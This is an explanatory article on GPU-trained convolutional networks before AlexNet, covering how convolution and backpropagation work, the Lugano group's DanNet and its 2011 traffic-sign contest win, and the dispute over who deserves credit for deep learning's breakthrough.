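# GPU convolutional networks that won competitions before AlexNet, and whether deep learning's breakthrough could have been delayed

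## Background: convolutional networks, graphics cards and image contests before 2011

A convolutional network is a type of neural network that learns to recognise patterns, most often in images. A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple calculating units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, became the leading method in computer vision in the early 2010s and has since spread through most of artificial intelligence.

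In 2011 and 2012, a small group at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland, won a series of image-recognition contests with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards. In autumn 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won the much larger ImageNet contest with a network now called AlexNet. Most accounts date deep learning's breakthrough to the Toronto win, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the Lugano researchers, argues that his own group came first. Whether the breakthrough depended on either group is a harder question than who deserves the credit.

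### How a convolutional network works

Suppose an image is five pixels wide and five high, with its two left columns dark (0) and the other three bright (1). A filter two pixels wide and two high has the weights −1 and +1 in each row. The program places the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the four products. All four pixels there are dark, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the −1s are over dark pixels and the +1s are over bright ones, so the sum is 2. After another step, all four pixels are bright and the weights cancel, so the sum is 0 again. The program does this at all sixteen positions to produce a four-by-four grid, called a feature map, with high values where the image changes from dark to bright.

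```
image          feature map     after max-pooling
0 0 1 1 1      0 2 0 0         2 0
0 0 1 1 1      0 2 0 0         2 0
0 0 1 1 1      0 2 0 0
0 0 1 1 1      0 2 0 0
0 0 1 1 1
```

Max-pooling then shrinks the map by dividing it into two-by-two blocks and keeping only the largest number in each. If the edge in the image were one pixel further left, the 2s would move to the first column of the map. They would still be in the left-hand blocks, so the pooled grid would not change. A shift to the right would move them into the neighbouring blocks and change the grid, so pooling tolerates only some shifts.

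The filter uses the same four weights at all sixteen positions. Connecting each of the 25 pixels separately to each of 16 units would have taken 400 weights, and a program with fewer weights needs fewer examples to set them well. Real networks run many filters side by side, pass each sum through a function that limits it, and stack the layers. Filters in the second layer slide over the maps from the first and detect combinations of edges, such as corners and strokes.

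The network learns these weights from labelled examples. It normally starts with small random values and improves them by backpropagation, which makes two passes for each example. The first, the forward pass, computes the network's output and compares it with the label. Suppose the edge filter above is already in place and feeds a single output unit, which multiplies each of the four pooled numbers by 0.1 and adds the results to get 0.4. The image is labelled as containing an edge, so the output should have been 1 and is 0.6 too low.

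The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error (here, half the square of the gap). Two of the output weights were multiplying a 2, so raising them reduces the error. Changing the other two has no effect because they were multiplying a 0. With a step size of 0.1, each of the first two weights gains 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12 and rises to 0.22. The correction then passes back through the pooling step to the positions that supplied the maxima, and raises the filter's +1 weights to 1.012. Given the same image again, the network outputs about 0.9. Training repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples, and researchers call one full pass an epoch.

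### Why deep networks were hard to train

The correction tends to shrink as it passes back through the layers. If each layer scales it by a quarter, about one four-thousandth of it is left after six layers, and the earliest layers hardly learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and in the 2000s researchers favoured unsupervised pre-training as a way around it. They fed unlabelled images to the first layer until its weights captured common patterns, then trained the second layer on the output of the first, and so on. They then ran backpropagation with labels, so the deep network started from sensible weights instead of random ones. The method was most promising when labelled images were scarce.

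The evidence that pre-training helped on a large labelled dataset was weaker than its popularity suggests. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) lists the best earlier results on a standard set of 10,000 test digits. A convolutional network with pre-training had an error rate of 0.39%, and one without it had 0.40%, a difference of one digit. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks failed under plain backpropagation or just needed more training time, and noted that this was almost impossible to test on an ordinary processor.

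The largest network Cireşan and colleagues trained had about 12 million weights, and the training set held 60,000 images, so the forward passes in one epoch took about 730 billion multiplications. Training could run for hundreds or thousands of epochs, which they estimated would take weeks or months on a standard serial computer. Clusters of computers helped little because they lost time passing messages between machines, and the special instructions that let a processor handle several numbers at once could speed up training fourfold at best.

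A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip built for video games, which require the same short calculation on many pixels at once. A convolutional layer requires nearly the same kind of calculation. None of the sixteen sums in the example above depends on any other, so sixteen small processors can do them at the same time. Until 2007, though, programmers had to write such calculations as drawing operations to run them on a GPU. That year the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language close to C. In January 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* that one epoch of a very large convolutional network took 35 minutes on a GPU and more than 35 hours on a conventional processor.

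### Hand-designed features and the test sets

In 2010, the standard method in computer vision used hand-designed features, which are image measurements that engineers choose in advance. The best known, SIFT, describes a small patch of an image by a histogram of its edge directions. A separate classifier, usually a support vector machine (a method that looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples), then learned to sort images by those measurements. Only the classifier was trained, whereas a convolutional network also learns the measurements, using backpropagation to tune them for the task.

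Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher and by his own account one of the sceptics, recalled the mood in a short history for Communications of the ACM. Before 2012, he wrote, the mainstream of his field did not believe that neural networks could compete with its hand-designed features, and it regarded small collections of images such as MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets". That judgement matters a good deal for the dispute over credit, because much of the early success of GPU-trained networks came on small images. Four collections come up again and again:

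- **MNIST** holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square and in shades of grey.
- **NORB** holds stereo pairs of photographs of three-dimensional objects, with only five different objects per class to train on.
- **CIFAR-10** holds colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images in each. Alex Krizhevsky, later the first author of the AlexNet paper, described it in his 2009 master's thesis at Toronto.
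- **ImageNet** holds over 14 million full-sized photographs, which paid workers on the internet sorted into some 22,000 categories. The yearly ImageNet contest, held from 2010, used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs.

The usual score on the first three is the error rate, the share of test images that the program labels wrongly. The ImageNet contest used top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Each photograph has only one label but may show several things, and the looser rule avoids counting it as an error when the program also names another object that is really there. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. A trained person's error is about 5%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

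The ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images in 2010, compared with 19,737 in PASCAL VOC, until then the main contest of its kind, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2%, using SIFT and a second hand-designed feature that encodes local texture. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%, using Fisher vectors, which condense thousands of local measurements into a long list of numbers. Nobody entered a deep learning system in either year, as *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) points out. So when the Lugano group began winning contests in 2011, there was no direct comparison between deep learning and these hand-designed methods on ImageNet, the test that most vision researchers would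 come to care about.

### From Fukushima to the ImageNet contest

The design was three decades old by then. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that Fukushima had built at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK and first reported in 1979. The network alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected a feature using the same pattern of connections at every position, with layers of "C-cells", each of which responded when at least one S-cell in its patch responded strongly. The S-cell layers performed convolution, and the C-cell layers performed something very like max-pooling. The network learned without labels, and so without backpropagation.

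Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1987), in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, combined shared weights with backpropagation to recognize speech sounds. Their network passed a short window along a recording to tell the sounds B, D and G apart. It got 98.5% of the test sounds right, against 93.7% for the best hidden Markov model (a statistical model of sound sequences) they trained for comparison. Training took a lot of computation for its day, using around 800 examples and at least 20,000 rounds of backpropagation on a four-processor supercomputer.

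Two years later, LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories did the same in two dimensions, using digits from real postal codes (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, 1989). Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent numbers to learn, because connections shared weights. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4% of the test characters.

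Malik credits LeCun with turning Fukushima's design into a convolutional network by training it with backpropagation, while Schmidhuber credits Waibel with this and LeCun's team with later improvements, especially for images. The dates favour Schmidhuber on the general idea, but Waibel's window moved only through time, and LeCun's was the first convolutional network trained by backpropagation to read images. LeCun and colleagues attributed weight sharing to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

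Hinton also co-wrote Waibel's paper. By 2010 he led the Toronto group, where Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were his students. LeCun had moved to New York University, where he and Rob Fergus worked on convolutional networks. In Lugano, Dan Cireşan wrote the GPU code in a team with Ueli Meier, Jonathan Masci, Luca Gambardella and Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber later named the team's family of networks DanNet. These groups knew one another's work and were a small minority. Malik remembers a joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, the field's main conference.

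The dates below for the early GPU work in 2004 and 2009 come from *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014).

- **1979:** Fukushima first reports the neocognitron.
- **1987:** Waibel and colleagues train a network with shared weights on speech by backpropagation.
- **1989:** LeCun and colleagues train a convolutional network on handwritten postal codes.
- **2004:** Oh and Jung run a neural network on a GPU.
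- **2007:** Nvidia releases CUDA.
- **2009:** Raina and colleagues use GPUs for unsupervised pre-training. The ImageNet dataset appears.
- **2010:** The Lugano group sets a record on MNIST with a plain, non-convolutional network on a GPU. The first ImageNet contest takes place.
- **2011:** The Lugano group publishes its GPU convolutional network and wins a traffic-sign contest in San Jose.
- **2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up has 26.2%.

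Hardly anyone contests these dates, but people disagree about how to interpret them. One dispute is whether the breakthrough came with the method's first clear victories, in Lugano, or with the result that changed the minds of people like Malik. Another is how much AlexNet owed to DanNet, which it resembled in several respects.

An event counts here as close to inevitable if removing any one person or group would have delayed it by no more than about two years. Cheap GPUs, CUDA and a published design were available to everyone by 2010, which suggests that another group would have made the breakthrough by about 2013. But very few people were trying, and the decisive contest depended on a single dataset. It is also unclear whether two groups succeeding within about a year of each other means that an outsider in 2010 could have predicted the result.

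## How the Lugano group trained deep networks on graphics cards

Researchers in Seoul ran a neural network on a graphics card in 2004, before the Lugano group did, and groups at Microsoft, Stanford, Bonn and Innsbruck followed before the end of 2010. By then, most parts of the Lugano method had already been published.

### Earlier networks on graphics cards

In *GPU implementation of neural networks* (2004), Oh and Jung used a graphics card to speed up a program that finds text in pictures. For each pixel, the program fed the surrounding 11-by-11 window to a small network, which classified the pixel as text or background. CUDA did not exist yet, so they had to express the calculation as drawing. They stored the weights in one texture (the kind of image that a game wraps around an object) and the pixels of many windows in another, then had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen. To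 find the colour of each screen pixel, the card multiplied a row of the first texture by a column of the second and added up the products, which is the same sum that a unit in a neural network computes. This made a trained network run faster but did not speed up training.

A year later, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard moved the training of a two-layer network onto the card as well. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) did the same for a convolutional network in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They "unrolled" each convolution by copying every patch of the image into its own row of a large table, so that one matrix multiplication could compute the whole layer. A five-by-five image and a two-by-two filter would give sixteen rows of four numbers, or 64 numbers from 25 pixels. The copying wastes memory, but programmers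 already had very fast routines for multiplying matrices. Unrolling made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on the card, so most of the gain did not need a GPU.

With CUDA, programmers no longer had to write their calculations as graphics operations. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng used it for unsupervised pre-training in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). They found that moving data could take far more time than calculating. Multiplying two matrices of a million numbers each took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5% of that. So they kept all the weights in the card's own memory throughout training and sent the images over in large batches. A four-layer network with 100 million weights then took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

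That same year in Bonn, Uetz and Behnke trained a deep network on a GPU using plain backpropagation on labelled images, without pre-training (*Large-scale Object Recognition with CUDA-accelerated Hierarchical Neural Networks*). Each unit took input from a small patch of the layer below, as in a convolutional network, but had its own weights instead of sharing them with units at other positions. The network had an error rate of 0.76% on MNIST and 2.87% on NORB, the best NORB result they knew of. They also trained it on 40,000 fairly large photographs, each 256 pixels square, of people, cars, trees and other everyday objects, and it misclassified 16.27% of the test photographs. This was two years before the Lugano group first won a contest.

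In *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig described a program library from Innsbruck that could train convolutional networks of any shape. Their computer had cost about €900 in autumn 2009, and they put the code online for anyone to use. But they timed only 1,000 training steps on each network and left full training runs for later, so they had no new record to report.

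| Work | What ran on the GPU | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | A finished network | 20 times | An ordinary processor |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Training a two-layer network | Over 3 times | A 3 GHz Pentium 4 |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Training a convolutional network | 3.1 to 4.1 times | An ordinary processor |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Unsupervised pre-training | 12 to 72 times | Two cores with optimised matrix routines |
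| Uetz and Behnke, 2009 | Training a network without shared weights | 7.7 to 82.2 times | One core, no manual optimisation |
| Strigl and colleagues, 2010 | Training convolutional networks | 3.3 to 23.7 times | Plain processor code |
| Strigl and colleagues, 2010 | Training convolutional networks | 1.8 to 8.3 times | Code using Intel's optimised libraries |

The other rows can't be ranked reliably because a speedup depends on the processor code used for comparison. In the last two rows, the same GPU program was 23.7 times faster than plain processor code but only 8.3 times faster than good processor code. Larger networks consistently sped up more because the card could do more of their calculations at once.

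### A plain deep network on MNIST

Dan Cireşan began his part of the work as a doctoral student in Timişoara, Romania, before he moved to Lugano. In 2010, he and his colleagues set an MNIST record with a network of five hidden layers, which had 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units. Each unit was connected to every unit in the layer below, and the network used no convolution, pooling or pre-training.

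A network with 12.11 million weights can easily memorize 60,000 training images and then fail on new ones. To prevent this, the group distorted the whole training set again before every epoch, so the network hardly ever received the same image twice. The program rotated or slanted each digit by up to 15 degrees (7.5 degrees for 1s and 7s, which look alike), changed its height and width by up to a fifth, and applied a random elastic distortion that imitates the unsteadiness of a writer's hand. Because the network trained only on distorted digits, the group could use the original 60,000 images to decide which version of it to keep.

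The chosen network misclassified 35 of 10,000 digits (0.35%), compared with 39 for the best earlier method. Its second-ranked answer was correct for 30 of those 35. Training took 114.5 hours on a single GTX 280 card. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than a CPU, which would have needed about six months at that ratio.

The new record was only four errors better than the old one. The stronger result is that plain backpropagation worked at all in a network of this size. This answered the group's original question by showing that deep networks had needed more computation and could do without pre-training on this task. Cireşan and colleagues also concluded that extra layers helped, but their evidence is mixed, because most of their deeper networks also had more weights. The deepest network, with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units, got 44 digits wrong, while one with four hidden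 layers and fewer weights got 41 wrong.

Computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, and the Lugano group wrote that this progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". If they were right, the date of the breakthrough depended more on the price of graphics cards than on new ideas.

### The convolutional network of January 2011

The group's next program ran a convolutional network on the GPU. Cireşan and colleagues started every weight at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05 and trained online, correcting the weights after each image. This was an unusual choice for a GPU, since all the parallel work had to come from a single image. Uetz and Behnke had found that correcting the weights after every 16 images took about as many epochs as online training but finished much sooner, because the larger batches gave the card more to do in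 parallel.

In the Lugano group's networks, convolutional layers alternated with max-pooling layers. LeCun's networks of the 1990s had shrunk their feature maps by averaging neighbouring values, but the Lugano group took the maximum instead. They cited a 2010 comparison by Scherer, Müller and Behnke, who found that max-pooling could make networks learn faster and do better on new images.

Each unit passed its sum *a* through a scaled hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve:

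y = 1.7159 × tanh(0.6666 × a)

A sum of 1 gives an output of almost exactly 1, and no sum gives more than 1.7159. The curve is steep near zero and flat at the ends. At *a* = 3 its slope is only about 7% of the slope at zero. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by this slope, so units with large sums hardly learn. This is one source of the vanishing gradient problem. The Lugano group trained the network without removing this problem, because fast hardware let them make enough small corrections.

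The number of weights grows quickly when every map in one layer connects to every map in the layer below. With 80 maps below, 100 above and five-by-five filters, a single layer has 200,000 weights. In their MNIST experiments, the group therefore connected each map to a random selection of the maps below it. They also distorted the digits as before and added small shifts.

None of these pieces was new. The scaled tangent came from LeCun's group, and the elastic distortions came from a 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, the conference version by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, cites two earlier papers for the random connections. The group's own contribution was a fast program that let them freely change the number of layers and maps and the size of the filters. In the conference version, they contrasted it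 with earlier GPU programs that were tied to one design or relied on general-purpose libraries. The Innsbruck library was also flexible, so the Lugano work differed mostly in that the group repeatedly used its program to train very large networks to completion.

### Dividing the work among threads

A GPU runs thousands of threads, each a small sequence of instructions, and programmers group them into blocks. The card in Raina and colleagues' experiments had 240 small processors in 30 clusters. Each block runs on one cluster, where its threads share a small amount of very fast memory. All threads can also use the card's much larger main memory, which is slower but works well when neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers. A good GPU program therefore splits its work into many independent calculations and reads data in an orderly way.

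The forward pass is easy to split into parallel work. Cireşan and colleagues gave each feature map its own block and each unit in the map its own thread. A block could hold at most 1,024 threads, so for larger maps each row got a block. Each thread started with the map's bias, an adjustable constant. It then multiplied its patch of each connected map in the layer below by the filter weights, added the products to the bias, applied the hyperbolic tangent and stored the result. All threads in a block needed the same filter weights at the same moment, so weight sharing reduced the time spent reading weights as well as the number of weights.

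In the backward pass, each unit in the later layer has an error signal, which measures how much a small change in the unit's sum would alter the final error. The program uses these signals to compute error signals for the layer below. It can push the signals down by giving each later unit a thread that adds a share of the unit's signal to every unit in its patch. But neighbouring patches overlap, so several threads may update the same number at once and corrupt the result. Making the threads take turns is very slow, and storing all the shares separately to add up afterwards requires far more memory accesses.

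The Lugano program instead pulled the error signals back by giving each unit in the earlier layer its own thread. The thread worked out which later units had used that unit, multiplied each one's error signal by the weight of the connection, and added up the products. It then multiplied the total by the slope of the hyperbolic tangent. No thread had to wait for another, because only one thread ever wrote to each number.

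The awkward part is working out which later units to read. Take a map 29 units wide and a five-by-five filter that moves two units at a time, which gives a later map 13 units wide. Counting from 0, later unit *x* covers positions 2x to 2x + 4. Position 10 therefore lies in the patches of later units 3, 4 and 5. The same is true vertically, so a unit at row 10 and column 10 collects signals from nine later units, while a unit in the corner collects from just one. For a filter of width *K* that moves *s* units at a time, the thread at position *i* reads every *x* inside the later map for which

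(i − K + 1) / s ≤ x ≤ i / s

Strigl and colleagues had faced the same choice and decided to push, partly because these uneven numbers at the borders made pulling complicated.

To update the weights, the program instead assigned a block of threads to each pair of connected maps and one thread to each weight in the filter between them. An extra row of threads handled the bias, but most threads in that row were idle.

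The newest Nvidia cards had a cache, a fast memory that automatically keeps recently used numbers, and the group relied on it instead of managing the memory by hand. Replacing a GTX 285 with a GTX 480 alone made the program two to three times faster. To check for mistakes, the group trained the same network from the same random start on a CPU and on the GPU for several epochs, and got identical results.

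### Results on digits, toys and small photographs

On MNIST, the error rate fell as Cireşan and colleagues added layers, from 1.02% with two hidden layers to 0.38% with four and 0.35% with seven. The deepest network also learned fastest per epoch, reaching 0.97% after three epochs, when the network with four hidden layers was still at 1.58%. Its final error rate only matched that of the plain network from 2010, but it used far fewer weights. Its lowest error during training was 0.27%, but picking that point would have required looking at the test answers, so 0.35% is the fair score.

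NORB, a dataset of stereo photographs of toys, was a harder test of learning from few examples. The group used a network with 300 maps in its first convolutional layer and 500 in its second, and averaged the results over 50 to 100 runs.

| Training on NORB | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original images | 7.86% |
| Images shifted by up to 5% | 4.71% |
| Original images plus fixed contrast filters | 3.94% |
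| Shifted images plus fixed contrast filters | 2.53% |

The last figure beat the 2.87% of Uetz and Behnke, but it depended heavily on the contrast filters. These were hand-designed features, 21 pixels wide, that the group chose in advance and training never changed. Without them the network would have missed the record by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with the group's claim that their feature extractors were learned and not carefully designed. The group acknowledged that NORB was unusual in this respect, and the filters did not help on the other two datasets.

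CIFAR-10 is better evidence for learned features, because the best Lugano network used raw pixels. The previous best result, an error rate of 20.40%, came from a group that had learned its features without labels. A Lugano network with 100 maps per layer had an error rate of 28.87% when it trained on the original images and 20.26% when the program shifted them by up to 5%, which is less than two pixels on an image 32 pixels wide. Tripling the number of maps lowered the error only to 19.51%, and a network with 400 maps did no better. Shifting the images therefore reduced the error more than ten times as much as tripling the maps did. The network clearly had to learn to tolerate small shifts from shifted examples, because max-pooling was not enough.

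The GPU program ran a little over 10 times faster than the processor version for small networks and more than 60 times faster for the largest. The processor version used an optimising compiler, but Cireşan and colleagues do not mention the kind of specialised libraries that cut the Innsbruck speedup to about a third. A similar correction would reduce the 60-fold speedup to about 20-fold, which would still let a small group try experiments that would otherwise take too long. The 100 runs behind the best NORB result, at about five epochs each, would have taken their processor program two years.

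### A traffic sign passes through the network

The network for the traffic-sign contest used the same kinds of layer. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) gives its full design. The program first crops each photograph to the sign and resizes it to 48 by 48 pixels, each with separate values for red, green and blue.

A filter seven pixels wide fits across a 48-pixel image in 48 − 7 + 1 = 42 positions, so the first layer produces maps of 42 by 42. Each of its 100 filters covers all three colours and has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, for a total of 14,700. Max-pooling then halves the width of the maps to 21. The filters in the next convolutional layer are four wide and cover all 100 maps, so each has 4 × 4 × 100 = 1,600 weights. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of the later layers.

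| Layer | Operation | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 filters, 7×7 | 100 maps, 42×42 | 14,700 |
| 2 | Max-pooling, 2×2 | 100 maps, 21×21 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 filters, 4×4 | 150 maps, 18×18 | 240,000 |
| 4 | Max-pooling, 2×2 | 150 maps, 9×9 | 0 |
| 5 | 250 filters, 4×4 | 250 maps, 6×6 | 600,000 |
| 6 | Max-pooling, 2×2 | 250 maps, 3×3 | 0 |
| 7 | 300 fully connected units | 300 numbers | 675,000 |
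| 8 | 43 output units | 43 numbers | 12,900 |

The network has 1,542,600 weights and 843 biases, or about 1.54 million parameters in total. Each output of the sixth layer depends on a region of the photograph 32 pixels square, and 250 × 3 × 3 = 2,250 of these outputs go into the fully connected layer. The output layer has one unit for each of the 43 kinds of sign. A final step called softmax turns the 43 outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

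One forward pass takes about 126 million multiplications. The plain MNIST network had eight times as many weights but used each only once per image, so it needed about a tenth of the multiplications. Convolution therefore needs fewer weights but more arithmetic, which a GPU does quickly. Under the January 2011 scheme, the first layer alone would give the card 4,200 blocks of 42 threads, with one block for each row of each map.

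### Averaging a committee

In March 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues lowered their MNIST error from 0.35% to 0.31% by combining several plain networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*). The group then combined convolutional networks in the same way and called the result a multi-column deep neural network, in which each column is a complete network.

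The columns train separately, and the program averages their output probabilities. Suppose three networks process a dark photograph of a 30 km/h sign. One gives "80" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4, so alone it would misread the sign. The other two give "30" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. The average for "30" is 0.63, so the committee gets the sign right. Averaging helps only if the networks tend to make mistakes on different images. Different random starting weights provide some variety, and the group added more by preparing the images in different ways. For the traffic signs, they used the original photographs and four versions with adjusted contrast, and trained five networks on each, which made 25 columns.

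Cireşan and colleagues tested the method most thoroughly on MNIST. They stretched or squeezed the digits to six standard widths, kept the originals as a seventh version, and trained five networks on each. The 35 networks had an average error of 0.44%. Averaging their outputs as a committee reduced the error to 0.23%, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. Different starting weights alone did not reliably produce enough variety among the networks. The five trained on the original digits had an average error of 0.47%, and their committee had an error of 0.46%. Committees of five did better on all six resized versions, and the error kept falling as the group combined networks trained on more versions.

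The committee's gain seems to come partly from averaging, and not only from its members having trained on more kinds of image between them. When the group trained one network on all seven versions together, its error was 0.52%, worse than that of the average committee member. Averaging also accounts for the record, since the average single network here was no better than the 0.40% that Simard and colleagues had reached with a convolutional network in 2003.

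The computing time for a committee grows in proportion to the number of networks in it. Each MNIST network took almost 14 hours to train, so all 35 needed about 20 days on a single card. The 25 traffic-sign networks took 37 hours to train on four cards. Once trained, they could classify 87 signs per second on one card, compared with 2,175 for a single network.

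## What the Lugano networks won, and by how much

IDSIA entered the committee of 25 networks in the final of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, held in San Jose in August 2011. The group also won contests in reading handwritten Chinese characters, tracing neurons in electron micrographs and finding dividing cells in breast tissue. The traffic-sign contest deserves the closest look because the group's claim to have beaten humans is based on it.

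### Traffic signs: a near-tie in January 2011

Researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen made the dataset from about ten hours of video recorded from a car on German roads during 2010. The camera caught each sign many times as the car approached. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, describe keeping 30 evenly spaced frames of each sign, which gave more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. They put all 30 images of a sign into the same part of the data, so no program could score by recognising a particular sign from its training set. They also cropped each image to leave only a narrow margin around the sign, so the programs didn't have to locate signs before classifying them.

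More than 20 teams took part in the online stage, which ran from 19 to 21 January 2011. They had received the training images seven weeks earlier and now received a first test set of just over 12,500 images. The prize was free conference registration. IDSIA's closest rivals were Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun of New York University, who also entered convolutional networks. The scores below come from the full leaderboard, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*.

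| Entry | Correct | Features |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, convolutional network plus a second classifier | 98.98% | Learned and hand-designed |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 98.97% | Learned |
| Human volunteers | 98.81% | |
| IDSIA, best convolutional network alone | 98.46% | Learned |
| Leuven, support vector machine | 97.88% | Hand-designed |
| Organisers' linear classifier | 96.32% | Hand-designed |

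The top two entries differed by about one image. IDSIA's winning entry averaged the outputs of a convolutional network with those of a small conventional network trained on histograms of edge directions, which the organisers supplied to everyone. IDSIA's best network without those hand-designed features made about 60 more errors than Sermanet and LeCun's, so the best result from learned features alone in January 2011 came from New York.

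Even the order of the top two means little. The website scored each entry immediately and at first allowed unlimited submissions. Stallkamp and colleagues complained that a few participants submitted many small variations, which amounts to tuning a program on the test answers, and they had to set a limit of ten entries partway through. The final list has nine entries from IDSIA and six from the New York team. Sermanet and LeCun's best is number 178 and IDSIA's is number 197, so if the numbers follow the order of arrival, IDSIA could see the score it had to beat.

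Not all convolutional networks did well. Another entrant, under the name "soumith", submitted several, and the best scored 94.41%, below the organisers' simple linear classifier.

The human score of 99.81% in Stallkamp and colleagues' table of results is a misprint for 98.81%. They divided the test set among 36 volunteers, who saw about 350 images each. The higher figure would put people well ahead of both networks, but the leaderboard and *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (Sermanet and LeCun, 2011) both give the lower one. The organisers' breakdown of the results also rules out 99.81%. The volunteers misread 2.61% of the speed-limit signs, which make up about a third of the images, so these mistakes alone amount to almost 0.9% of the whole test. Some of the human errors were misclicks, which the volunteers could not correct because the program moved on to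 the next image after a single click.

### The final in San Jose

The organisers held back a second test set of 12,630 images for the conference. They wanted to see whether the teams could reproduce their results, and new images removed any advantage a team could have gained by labelling the January images by hand.

In the meantime, IDSIA dropped the classifiers that used hand-designed features from its entry and relied on its committee of convolutional networks alone. In *Man vs. Computer* (2012), the organisers' report on the final, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues write that one of the committee's contrast adjustments, which sharpens edges, came from Sermanet and LeCun's approach. The error counts below are calculated from the percentages in that report.

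| Entry | Correct | Errors in 12,630 images |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA, committee of convolutional networks | 99.46% | about 68 |
| Best human | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average human | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Sermanet and LeCun, convolutional network | 98.31% | about 213 |
| Random forest of 500 decision trees | 96.14% | about 488 |
| Organisers' linear classifier | 95.68% | about 546 |

IDSIA won clearly. Sermanet and LeCun made three times as many errors, and this time IDSIA's networks took only pixels as input.

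Averaging probably explains part of the change since January, because IDSIA averaged 25 networks and the New York team apparently entered just one. Sermanet and LeCun had also improved their network after the online stage, using more filters and greyscale images, and reported 99.17% on the January test set, whose answers the organisers had published by then. On new images, the New York team's score fell to 98.31%. These images may have been a little harder for programs, because the organisers' linear classifier also scored lower on them, but people did equally well on both sets and IDSIA improved.

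IDSIA's lead over hand-designed features is harder to judge, but a factor of two is a fairer estimate than the factor of seven suggested by the final. In January, IDSIA's error rate was about half that of the Leuven team's support vector machine, then the strongest method that was not a neural network. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's permanent results page has no Leuven entry for the final, where IDSIA made about a seventh as many errors as the best program that was not a neural network, a random forest. IDSIA's final entry was much stronger than its January one, so it might have beaten Leuven by more than a factor of two.

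Sermanet and LeCun also tried leaving their network's filters at random values and training only the classifier on top. The network still got 97.33% of the January images right, which beat almost every team using hand-designed features. Much of the accuracy on this task evidently came from the arrangement of the layers rather than from learned filters.

### Did the network beat people?

In the abstract of their 2012 conference paper, Cireşan and colleagues wrote that their method "outperforms humans by a factor of two" on traffic signs. Whether this is true depends on which of the competition organisers' two human baselines is used.

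To measure the average human score, 32 volunteers each classified a random batch of 400 test images, with each image going to only one person. They saw each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with stronger contrast, then clicked one of 43 buttons. Together they made about 147 errors, 2.2 times as many as the committee of networks.

With this design, an unlucky volunteer could get a batch full of dark and blurry signs, so the organisers ran a second experiment in which one person classified the entire test set over several sessions. They gave eight people the same 500 practice images and picked the one who did best, who then made about 99 errors on the test set, 1.5 times as many as the committee. The claim "twice as good as humans" therefore holds for the average volunteer but not for the best of these eight.

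Stallkamp and colleagues tested whether the committee's lead over the best human could be luck. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one side got right and the other got wrong, and found a probability of about 1.4% that a gap this large would arise by chance. But McNemar's test assumes that the images are independent, and the test set contained 30 photographs of each of only 421 signs. The committee led by about 31 images, roughly the number taken of a single sign. More than 15% of its errors came from one diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which it misread whenever the camera had overexposed the yellow centre. Replacing a few signs in the test set could have changed the margin noticeably, so the 1.4% estimate is too low.

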